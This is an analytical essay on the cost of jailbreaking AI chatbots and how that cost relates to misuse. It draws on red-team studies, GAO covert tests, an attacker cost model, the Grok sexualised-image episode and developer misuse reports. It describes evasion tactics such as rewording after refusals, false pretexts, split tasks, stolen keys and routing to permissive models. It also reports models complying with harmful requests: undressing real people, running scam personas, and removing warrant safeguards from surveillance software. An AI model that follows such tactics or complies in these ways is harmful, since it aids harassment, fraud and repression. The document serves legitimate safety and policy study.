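Some of the difference between the Fable models may come from better attack tools. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other models, when a stronger open-weight model was available to write the attacks. He considers the direction of the change reliable but not its size. One reason he trusts the direction is that a better attacker should have done better everywhere, yet Fable 5.1 resisted the elaborate attack about twice as well as Fable 5 on child safety. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would show how much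 of the difference comes from the attacker, but he hasn't done so.

Another reason Fable 5 did well is that it returned nothing to 44% of the attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only the attempts that got a reply, the elaborate attack worked about equally well on both models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. The missing replies matter for understanding how Fable 5 resists attacks, but less for the cost of attacking it, because an attacker who gets no reply still has to try again.

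The exact rates depend heavily on the judges and the voting rule. The rate for Opus 4.8 would fall from 5.76% to 1.37% if all five judges had to agree, and rise to 10.39% if one vote were enough. Under the one-vote rule, Opus 4.8 would look slightly easier to break than Fable 5.1. Fable 5 is the most resistant under every rule. In the first version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), dated June 15, three judges decided by majority, and the strongest attack broke Opus 4.8 on at least 11% of requests. Franco later replaced that panel because one judge had approved almost everything, and the figure fell to 8.5%.

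FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and the study is consistent with that result because Franco's software wrote a new attack for each request, and a successful attack might work only once. One success may be enough for someone who wants a single fraudulent document, but someone with fifty technical questions would fail on most of them.

Franco did not try to reproduce the filters and monitoring around a finished product, which he expects would lower the success rates further.

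### The easiest models stay easy

Davies needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one company's latest model in biology and 30 minutes for another's. UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. FAR.AI's results from the summer of 2026 varied similarly. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost about $58, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two rival models.

Open-weight models are even easier to jailbreak. The summary of Davies's talk describes them as 15 times easier to compromise than closed models. If the comparison is with the model that took 5 hours, an open-weight model would take about 20 minutes. Users can also switch off any separate monitoring and use simple techniques to cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, after which they don't need a jailbreak.

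A page from the US House Homeland Security Committee describes a demonstration of AI models with their refusals removed, held for members of Congress. One member said afterwards that the models, which came from the US and abroad, had answered questions about making weapons. This confirms that people can remove a model's refusals, but not that the answers were correct.

The cost of removing safeguards from an open-weight model was already low, so it can't fall much further. But the models are improving. In a July 2026 evaluation listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. An attacker therefore gets a more capable model each year for the same effort, and one closer to the best available.

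A developer might be able to prevent this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, because a jailbreak can't bring out what the model never learned. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models and did little damage to their other abilities. But the protection might not survive fine-tuning, in which someone trains the downloaded model further on new data. The models were also specialised for biology, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for chatbots.

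### Covert tests of four popular chatbots

Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to get usable plans from chatbots that most people can access, rather than measuring how often attacks succeed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers their tests of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in the spring of 2026.

After talking to experts, GAO chose two attack scenarios, one intended to kill many people and the other to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario. All four produced plans, each in less than 12 hours.

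In every test, GAO investigators ran into safeguards such as refusals, deleted information or suspended accounts, and got past them using common techniques. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable. Experts also advised on which parts investigators could safely test.

GAO released the results on November 18, 2026. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the four companies told GAO they continually test their systems, update their safeguards and use several layers of protection. All four also said they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, acknowledged these assurances but said that the technology in its current state "can be dangerous". Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog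 gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that Maggie Hassan, the senator who requested the tests, plans to hold hearings in the new year.

Four cases are enough to show that a persistent user could get past the safeguards of popular chatbots using existing methods. It is also unlikely that such attempts usually fail, because if each had a 47% chance of success, all four would succeed only about 5% of the time (0.47^4). Assuming the four chatbots were about equally hard to break and the tests were independent, we can be 95% confident that the chance was above 47%.

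GAO tested each chatbot only once, gave them different tasks and did not disclose which one produced which plan, so the tests can't show which chatbot is safest. They also can't show whether jailbreaking had become faster, because there was no earlier round to compare with.

The 12 hours are hard to compare with UK AISI's times. They cover producing a whole plan, so getting past the safeguards may have taken much less time. GAO also warns that the time depends on the topic and the user's experience, and a beginner might have needed longer. Because the tests were covert, the investigators presumably faced the same account enforcement as anyone else, which UK AISI did not face in its automated attacks.

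GAO also notes that the information in the plans was not new. The chatbots assembled it within hours instead of the weeks or months it would otherwise have taken. The time saved is relevant to premise 4, not to the price of a jailbreak.

GAO succeeded with all four chatbots, while FAR.AI failed to break two of the four models it tested that summer. These results don't necessarily conflict, because GAO's investigators needed only one plan from each chatbot and could respond to each refusal as it came, whereas FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks with attacks that didn't adapt. The companies had also released newer models by then. Neither of GAO's scenarios was biological, so its results are weak evidence about biological misuse, the area in which companies have invested most.

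### Where the cost has fallen and where it has risen

Jailbreaking has become harder most clearly for people who want a reusable biology jailbreak for a leading closed model. The time UK AISI's experts needed to find one rose from minutes to hours, and FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models it tested. Cyber jailbreaks of Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models have probably become harder too, although Franco's study is the main independent evidence and covers only Anthropic.

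Jailbreaking chatbots for fraud and other common crimes has not become comparably harder. Fable 5 was harder to break than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 seems to have lost that gain. Jailbreaking also remains cheap for anyone willing to use a poorly defended chatbot or an open-weight model.

Automation has saved the most effort for skilled attackers who need many jailbreaks, because they can build a tool once and keep using it. A novice benefits only if someone else makes the tool available, or if common techniques are already enough, as they were in GAO's tests.

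Premise 1 is therefore more accurate as a claim that unrestricted help at a given level of ability is getting cheaper than as a claim that every model is getting cheaper to jailbreak, which is too broad. An attacker who wanted the best available help with hacking in January 2026 had to get past a closed model's safeguards. If the gap that UK AISI measured holds, he could download a model of about the same ability between May and August and remove its refusals himself. But the best closed models would have improved by then too, so he would still have to jailbreak one to get the most capable help.

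## When a lower cost changes who attacks and how often

Cheaper jailbreaks lead to more misuse only if the earlier expense or effort was deterring some attackers. Ehghaghi and colleagues rely on this idea when they argue that safeguards don't have to be perfect, as long as breaking them takes more resources than realistic attackers will commit. They take it from computer security, where engineers rate a system by its "work factor", the effort an intruder needs to break in. How much cheaper chatbot jailbreaks increase misuse depends a lot on what else misuse requires of the attacker.

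### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a person misuses a chatbot whenever he expects to gain more than it costs him:

p × V > F/n + m + D

V is what the answer is worth to the attacker if it works, and p is the chance that it works. F is the cost of searching for a jailbreak, and n is the number of uses that share that cost. m is the cost of each use, including query charges and the attacker's time. D is the expected loss from getting caught, so a 1% chance of a $4,000 fine makes D $40.

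This model is only an illustration, because nobody knows V for a stalker or a terrorist, and few people make this kind of calculation before committing a crime. But it is useful for working out when F matters. The dollar figures from Timm and colleagues, such as $206 for a confirmed cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5, are estimates of F for one AI model.

Now suppose automated search cuts F from $10,000 to $100, while m and D together stay at $50.

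| Attacker | Search cost per use before | Search cost per use after | Saving | Expected gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker, one use | $10,000 | $100 | $9,900 | falls from $10,050 to $150 |
| Member of a group of 1,000, one use each | $10 | $0.10 | $9.90 | falls from $60 to $50.10 |

Lone attackers who expect to gain between $150 and $10,050 would have given up before but now go ahead. In the group, the change affects only members who expect to gain between $50.10 and $60, and there are probably few of them. Cheap search therefore matters most to people who can't get a jailbreak from someone else.

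The search cost per use depends on how many times a jailbreak is used, not how many people use it. Someone who uses his own jailbreak 1,000 times also pays $10 per use at the old price, so cheap search makes little difference to him either.

In a group, though, one person usually finds the jailbreak and the others copy it, so the others do no searching whether or not jailbreaks become easier to find. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* cites reporting by Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media on a group of this kind, whose members share ways around the safeguards of image generators and use them mostly to harass women. Services that resell jailbroken access also spread the cost of finding jailbreaks over many users by charging a fee.

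People who copy a jailbreak still need someone to find it first. A hobbyist willing to spend up to $500 to impress his group would search for one if the search cost $100, but not if it cost $10,000. A cheaper search could therefore bring jailbreaks to groups that had none, and the $9.90 saving would then understate the effect of the lower cost.

### Why cheap search weakens patching

Patching a jailbreak limits n, the number of times attackers use it. If attackers use a jailbreak r times a day and the developer blocks it after T days, then n = r × T.

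Suppose a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and a group uses it 100 times a day. If the developer takes 100 days to block it, the group gets 10,000 uses at $1 each. If the developer blocks it after one day, the group gets 100 uses at $100 each, which might put most of the group off. But if the cost of finding a jailbreak also falls a hundredfold, to $100, this cancels out the faster patching and each use costs $1 again.

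Speed has a similar effect. If finding a replacement takes three days and each jailbreak lasts one day, the group has a working jailbreak a quarter of the time. If the search takes two hours, the group has one 92% of the time (24 hours out of every 26).

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer whose patching schedule is close to the fast one here. It updates its models and classifiers every 24 hours, using jailbreaks caught by its own filters, posted online or reported for a reward. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might spend. This makes sense when each jailbreak takes weeks of expert work, but much less sense when a seller can produce another for $100, because the developer would then be paying people to make more.

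*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model of a related problem. In the model, an attacker and a defender both look for the same software vulnerability, and the defender repairs it after finding it. The attacker gives up once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate reaches a threshold. That threshold rises in proportion to the target's value and the productivity of the attacker's search, and falls as the cost of attacking rises. If the attacker's search becomes ten times as productive and the defender's discovery rate stays the same, the defender has to repair flaws ten times as fast to keep deterring the attacker. The model concerns software flaws, so it supports the argument about jailbreaks only by analogy.

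These calculations assume that patching one jailbreak leaves the next one just as easy to find. If a patch blocks a whole family of related jailbreaks, it raises F as well as lowering n, so cheap search does less damage. Sharing a jailbreak can also hurt attackers, because the developer is more likely to notice one that thousands of people use. Attackers who search cheaply and keep what they find to themselves are therefore best placed to avoid patching.

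### The same trade-off in hacking

Hackers also pay a large cost up front and recover it over many victims. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe this with a deliberately simple model of an exploit, a method of taking advantage of a software flaw:

value = profit per exploit × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

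Multiplying the earlier inequality by n and moving the costs of each use to the left gives almost the same thing:

n × (p × V − m − D) > F

In both, an attack pays when the profit from each use, multiplied by the number of uses, exceeds a fixed cost. Carlini and colleagues differ mainly in counting only money and having no separate term for getting caught. They chose to study profit-seeking criminals, partly because they thought states already had the resources for sophisticated attacks.

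In their model, hackers have mostly ignored obscure software because an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Attackers therefore need a program with many users to recover the cost. The high fixed cost also pushes them towards crude methods that work on everyone, such as encrypting all of a victim's files and demanding a ransom. Reading each victim's emails for the best blackmail material would earn more per person but take far too long.

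Language models reduce both the fixed cost and the work per victim. Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet check 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54, and 19 of those reports were real, including three severe flaws. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw, not counting the time people spent checking its reports. A criminal would need to make 9 cents from each of 1,000 users to recover $90. The researchers thought this was still too expensive in 2025, but expected it to become profitable as models got cheaper.

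The cost has since fallen for well-guarded software too. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda on the same model, cites a flaw that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in the operating system OpenBSD. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and the search took about 1,000 runs costing less than $20,000 in total. At roughly $20 a run, he argues, attackers now ask how many attempts they can afford rather than which targets are worth the effort.

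For a criminal who needs a jailbreak to get a chatbot's help, the price of the jailbreak adds to the fixed cost of an attack. Cutting that price from $10,000 to $100 would make many small targets worth attacking, but it would save a gang with a million potential victims only about a cent per victim.

### Harms that grow with volume and harms that need one success

Some kinds of misuse, such as scam messages, fake news and sexual images of real people, do more damage as their volume grows. One more scam message does little harm, and a scammer whose message fails can send another. But a single successful mass-casualty attack is a disaster, even if every other attempt fails.

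For the first kind of harm, a cheaper search mostly brings in small operators. When F falls from $10,000 to $100, someone planning 500 scam messages saves $19.80 per message, while someone planning a million saves less than a cent per message and so has little reason to send more. A large scammer cares more about m, which a chatbot lowers by writing each message for him. He may not need a jailbreak, because a scam message can look like ordinary business correspondence.

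Attackers who work in bulk can also tolerate an unreliable jailbreak. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of an attacker's attempts fail, he loses only about 10% of the value. In one test, they had a model search more than 80,000 scanned pages of government records for social security numbers. They needed a simple jailbreak to do this, and the model still refused 1,067 of the images. They didn't bother with a better jailbreak because so few pages were affected.

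A would-be mass murderer needs every step in a chain to work. His chance of success is then the product of the chances at each step, as lucavauda notes in discussing cyberattacks. If one of those chances is zero, extra attempts at the other steps don't help, so a jailbreak that gets him answers to nine questions out of ten may still leave him stuck on the tenth.

Cheaper search could still increase this risk by letting more people try, because the inequality leaves out budgets. For someone who wants to kill thousands of people, V may be large enough to justify a $10,000 search, but he might not have $10,000. Clymer and colleagues define a novice attacker as someone with less than $30,000 to spend. A $10,000 search would take more than a third of that budget, while a $100 search would hardly affect it.

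Suppose the lower cost leads ten more people to make a serious attempt, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one additional successful attack is then about 1%. That would be a serious increase in risk from so few people, whereas ten more scammers would barely change the crime figures.

Safeguards also have to meet different standards for the two kinds of harm. Stopping 90% of fake images prevents most of the damage, but stopping 90% of attempts at mass murder may not be good enough, especially if the remaining attackers can keep trying.

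### The sexualised images made with Grok

In December 2025, xAI added image editing to the version of its Grok chatbot that runs on the social network X, leaving almost no barrier to misuse. Users could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Many asked it to undress women.

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to a New York Times count in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The Times estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated just over 3 million sexualised images, including those of men and children. It found 101 sexualised images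 of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, which implies more than 23,000 overall.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a separate count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over 24 hours. That is around 160,000 a day, not far from the New York Times average of 200,000.

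*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, collected 20,000 images that Grok made for 8,500 users between December 25 and January 1. Bouchaud could judge gender from a face or first name for only about three in ten of the people requesting images, and about 83% of those seemed to be male. When users mentioned Grok in a reply, they were nearly always replying to someone else's post. Slightly more than half of the images showed people in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing, and only 6% showed recognisable public figures. Most of the people pictured were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

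Most of this abuse did not involve jailbreaking. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) says that users "did not need to circumvent the system", because Grok complied with simple requests. Some people, including members of the Telegram group, did look for ways around safeguards, but they can't account for millions of images.

In terms of the model, F was close to zero. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that X had introduced the feature free of charge, with daily limits, so m was also close to zero. Users made their requests in public, which suggests they thought D was low as well. With so little to deter them, a passing whim was enough to prompt a request.

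Making and sharing such images used to take four steps, according to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026): finding a capable tool, obtaining a photo of the target, generating the image in private and distributing it somewhere else. On X, a single public reply did all four. Demand for these images already existed. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found 16,876 requests for nude images on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where people without the tools asked others to make them. About three-quarters of the requests were for pictures of people who weren't celebrities. Only 22.6% received a reply that the researchers could match to the request, whereas Grok answered its users straight away.

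Low cost made the flood of images possible, but publicity probably set off the sudden jump at the end of December. Image editing was already available and free in the nine days before, when Grok posted one-fourteenth as many images, so low cost can't explain the jump. On December 31, Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. His post gave the feature enormous publicity and may have made using it this way look acceptable.

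### What happened after X introduced limits

X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users on January 8 or 9. According to AI Forensics, paying users accounted for 22% of images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. X then announced it would block requests for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. On January 13 and 14, fewer than 10% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, down from about half in late December.

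A subscription works like a search cost because the user pays it once, however many images they make. At an illustrative $8 a month, a single image costs $8, while 100 images cost 8 cents each. The paywall should therefore have deterred casual users far more than persistent ones. It probably also raised D a little, since a payment makes a user easier to identify. Refuge, a British charity that supports victims of domestic abuse, accepted that the paywall might slightly reduce the number of images and improve traceability. But it called the change "the monetisation of abuse" and said traceability meant little when so few cases ended in conviction.

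The limits didn't stop the abuse. OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) says that Reuters retested Grok and found it still produced sexualised images of people without their consent. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such material was still on the platform. The restrictions also covered only Grok's account on X. Its separate app and website kept generating sexual content, and when the paywall began, users could still make images in the app without a subscription.

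Fontana and colleagues have the best measurement of what remained. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok from February 19 to March 27, 2026, and could analyse 50,041 in which it had made an image. A language model flagged likely abuse, and a person checked every flagged case. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05%, a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. The figure falls to 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users said the picture was of themselves.

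This 3% is not directly comparable with the 53% that Bouchaud found in late December, because he counted any image of a person in minimal clothing, whatever the user had asked for. Image-making was also much less common overall. At least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in his sample asked for an image, whereas Grok produced one in about 2.5% of the conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected. The measures differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest a real decline.

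The remaining 1,526 cases of abuse came from just 839 users, and 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active users made about 34 images each. One would expect this if the limits had driven away casual users and left the committed ones, but nobody measured how concentrated the abuse was before the limits, so it may have been just as concentrated then.

The share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell very quickly after X introduced the limits, and the limits are the most likely reason. But their effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened in January. Users may have tired of the joke, several governments opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok.

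### Whether other obstacles matter more

The main objection to premise 2 is that motive, skill, materials and fear of arrest limit most attackers more than the price of a jailbreak does.

This objection doesn't fit the Grok images well. Plenty of people had the motive, as the 4chan requests had already shown. Grok supplied the skill, and the photos were already on X. Fear of arrest didn't stop the thousands of users who made their requests in public. It might deter more people if governments enforced the law more strictly, but new laws alone may not be enough. Fontana and colleagues cite Cuevas and Ribeiro, who studied three forums where people make such images and found that a new US regulation had not suppressed the activity. The European Union's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in early December 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle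 (2026) asks whether Europe needs more rules or needs to enforce the ones it has.

Effort seems to have kept many people from making and sharing these images. Most of that effort went into finding a tool, learning to use it and distributing the result, so the episode is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. Still, it suggests that if a chatbot refuses such requests, the effort of getting around the refusal will deter many casual abusers. A jailbreak that anyone can copy would remove most of that protection.

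The objection is much stronger for a mass-casualty attack. Very few people want to carry out a biological attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lone novice who does has a 10% chance of getting the materials, a 1% chance of doing the laboratory work correctly and a 50% chance of avoiding arrest until he has finished. His overall chance of success is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, even if a chatbot answers every question he asks. A good enough answer might improve some of these chances, but making the jailbreak cheaper to find would not.

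An automated search might even make arrest more likely. The developer's filters will flag many of its queries, and in the system Clymer and colleagues describe, staff report the worst cases to the police. For this attacker, an automated search that costs $100 in query charges could have a much larger D than a patient search by hand. He could avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on his own computer, but then the search cost would no longer matter to him.

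The cost of finding a jailbreak could still determine whether a novice attacks if he has the motive and most of the means but little money left. If he has $25,000 and needs $20,000 for equipment, he can't afford a $10,000 search but can afford a $100 one. There can't be many people in this position, and Timm and colleagues found no universal biology jailbreak for anywhere near $100.

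## Who uses jailbreaks: hobbyists, criminals and state-backed groups

Premise 3 is that the feared misusers exist and use jailbreaks. Developers have caught many criminals, spies and propagandists misusing chatbots, but it is less clear how much these groups rely on jailbreaks. Most of the misusers in public reports either were never refused or got past a refusal with a simple excuse. The more organised ones seem to have put more work into getting accounts than into persuading chatbots to answer.

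### Where the evidence comes from

There is no public estimate of the share of chatbot misuse that involves a jailbreak. The evidence comes from several kinds of sources, each of which misses some of those who misuse chatbots.

Developers have the best view of misuse because they can read what people typed, but they report only the cases they caught and chose to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel the company found, not as typical misuse. Developers also can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

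Detection probably also skews the evidence about who uses jailbreaks. A good jailbreak makes a harmful request look innocent, so the people with the best ones may be the hardest to catch. An automated search for jailbreaks should be easier to notice, unless the attacker practised on an open-weight model first.

Researchers who monitor criminal forums and markets can see what is for sale, but sellers exaggerate and some cheat their customers. An advertisement is evidence that someone hopes to find buyers, not that the product works or that anyone uses it.

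Security companies investigate break-ins and sometimes find tools that no AI developer has seen. They also sell protection, which gives them a reason to make threats sound serious. Google both develops the Gemini models and sells security services.

Studies of chat logs usually depend on people who agreed to share them, and few criminals would agree. Biasini's team at Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, instead collected, without consent, the logs that AI coding tools had left on threat actors' own machines (*Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, 2026). The sample probably leaves out the most careful attackers, because it includes only people careless enough to leave their logs where Talos could find them.

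### Hobbyists, researchers and paid testers

Many people who look for jailbreaks have no harmful project in mind. Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts, including "Do Anything Now" and similar prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 131 communities of jailbreakers, but only 28 accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. One of the most effective prompts had been online for over 240 days. So a few dedicated people were supplying jailbreaks that stayed online for months, where anyone could copy them. The study counted prompts rather than uses, so it doesn't show how many readers wanted them for something harmful.

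Some of this hobby has since become paid work. The thousands of people who entered Gray Swan's contest and the outsiders Anthropic paid to attack Fable 5 looked for the same jailbreaks a criminal would, but they reported what they found. Their jailbreaks add to misuse only if they leak, or if the people who found them publish them before the developer blocks them. The Telegram group that shared ways around Grok's safeguards is different because its members' hobby was harassing people.

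Testers and criminals are also hard to tell apart in practice. Biasini found many users looking for software flaws to report for a reward, and others writing malware or running criminal campaigns. Anthropic describes a hacker who broke into companies and extorted them, and who also claimed that two of his victims had paid him rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws. In a Chinese espionage operation that targeted about fifty organisations, two of the operators were computing undergraduates. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

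Developers already struggle to tell attackers from defenders by their requests, and in the Chinese case the spies were also students.

### The cases that Anthropic caught

Anthropic's report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas:

- cyber operations
- influence operations, meaning covert campaigns to sway public opinion
- surveillance
- scams and fraud
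- biological misuse
- conventional weapons
- illicit distillation, meaning secretly copying Claude's abilities by training another model on its answers.

The people involved ranged from a lone hacktivist to Chinese police and a Russian espionage group.

Excluding distillation, there are 37 cases. Anthropic doesn't call any of them a jailbreak, but a few fit the definition because Claude refused a request and the user then found wording that it accepted. The table groups the main ways people got Claude's help, and some cases belong in more than one row.

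| How the user got help | Examples | Was it a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded a request after a refusal | Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic, an election manipulation platform in Malaysia, surveillance of Chinese citizens | Yes, a one-off jailbreak |
| Gave a false identity or hid the purpose | A Chinese weapons project whose author posed as a US defence manufacturer | Only if Claude would have refused an honest request |
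| Split the work into harmless-looking pieces | Iranian phishing tools, guided rockets in Yemen | Usually not |
| Used stolen access keys | Data thieves and a French-speaking hacktivist | No |
| Sent refused requests to another company's model | A platform for virologists | No |
| Met no refusal that Anthropic mentions | Fake dating apps, a national surveillance system in Mali | No |

Anthropic describes refusals or blocked requests in only about a quarter of the 37 cases. It may have left some out, but if most of these users had needed a jailbreak, it would probably have described refusals far more often.

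### Rewording, false pretexts and split tasks

The clearest jailbreaks in the report took very little effort. A police academy student in China asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing dissent. Claude refused, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring.

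In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator was running a propaganda campaign through a local radio station. He used Claude to score the station's staff on their articles, partly for political loyalty. When Claude objected to the political part, he relabelled that criterion in neutral terms and kept the scoring. He also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and he settled for a version that cited anonymous sources.

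A Turkish company's platform for manipulating Malaysian elections ran about a thousand fake accounts on X. Claude identified one of the platform's documents as political defamation and refused to help, so the user negotiated softer wording and kept building the platform.

These users found what they needed within a few minutes of conversation, so an automated search for jailbreaks would have saved them almost no time. It might have helped only with the requests that Claude kept refusing.

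Other users try to get past safeguards by splitting up the work instead. An Iranian threat actor used free Claude accounts to build phishing pages and malware to target people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards were less consistent when he broke the project into ordinary web development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions.

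A group in northern Yemen did something similar with software for guided rockets and missiles. It hid what the software was for and divided the work between sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, and the test seems to have failed, since members asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude, which made the ban much less effective.

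### Stolen keys and disguised accounts

In three of the cyber cases, attackers used API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Businesses use these codes to give their software access to a model, and any use is charged to the key owner's account.

Hackers whom Anthropic suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key to attack other organisations. The key lasted about three weeks. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing his traffic with that of the rightful owners. He went after 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14.

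In the third case, a Russian-speaking extortionist stole keys from an AI company and then attacked about thirty others in roughly four days. He hoped to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released, but he failed.

With a stolen API key, an attacker can search for a jailbreak while the key's owner pays for the queries and gets the blame, though the model is just as likely to refuse. The attacker could also continue through many flagged attempts before the developer worked out who was sending them or the owner cancelled the key.

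Other users hid their location. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so people there used VPNs, foreign phone numbers or resellers. The maker of fake news in Bangladesh went through 29 accounts. Such methods get around account enforcement rather than Claude's refusals, and they are the most common kind of evasion in the report.

### Cases with nothing to get past

The largest scam in the report did not require a jailbreak. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 fake people. In two weeks of April 2026, these fake people talked to at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, which Claude will do for anyone, and the payments that made it a scam happened elsewhere. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, for example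 when a user mentioned a serious illness, but the reply stayed in character.

In Mali, one consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. At his request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Most of the work was software engineering. In a surveillance case from Iran, Claude refused requests to profile people but agreed to many requests to build tools for profiling them.

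Two researchers working on venoms and toxins also met little resistance, which Anthropic says was by design. Its biology classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, while the researchers were studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic does not claim they meant harm.

Cheaper jailbreaks would make no difference to people like these. But if developers tightened safeguards to cover such requests, some of these users would need a jailbreak for the first time, and its price would matter to them.

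### What happened on the best-defended models

All the cases other than distillation involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards, and it was illicit distillation. That case was probably Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that tried to copy Fable's skill at cyberattacks. Zhipu gave up on Fable and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, because its staff thought those had weaker safeguards.

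The result fits the earlier tests in which Fable 5 was hard to jailbreak for cyberattacks, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Fable is one of Anthropic's newer models, so people have had less time to try misusing it, and the general public can't use Mythos. A jailbreak that worked very well on either model might also have gone unnoticed.

Two of the biology cases show more directly how strong safeguards affect someone who keeps trying. In one, a researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher sent thousands of messages over several weeks to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among its weakest. Anthropic thinks the help was mostly clerical and much less useful than a stronger model's would have been.

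The other case involved a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, covert access to US models from countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The platform's developer built a system that sent such requests to a competitor's more permissive model instead of looking for a jailbreak. He also built a test that failed if any of these requests reached Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but he was back within days.

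Both examples support FAR.AI's point that people refused by one model will try another. They also suggest that the effect of a refusal depends on which model people switch to. The bird flu researcher got a worse assistant, while the platform's customers may have lost very little.

### Google's reports from 2025 and 2026

Google's reports are useful for comparison because they cover nearly two years and deal mainly with hackers. The earliest, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), described the jailbreak attempts Google had seen as basic and reliant on public prompts. According to Computer Weekly, Google had found only a "handful". In one, a state-backed group pasted public jailbreak prompts into Gemini and added a coding request. Gemini wrote some harmless conversion code but refused the next step.

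By November, hackers had started using cover stories to get around refusals. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker with links to China who asked Gemini how to exploit a computer system he had already broken into. Gemini refused, but helped after he claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. He seems to have learned from this, because he later used the same excuse for other tasks, including phishing. An Iranian state-sponsored group posed as students working on a university project or a paper on cybersecurity.

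The competition excuse was a partly reusable jailbreak. It was probably far from universal, but the attacker only needed an excuse that worked often enough, and he found one by hand on his second attempt.

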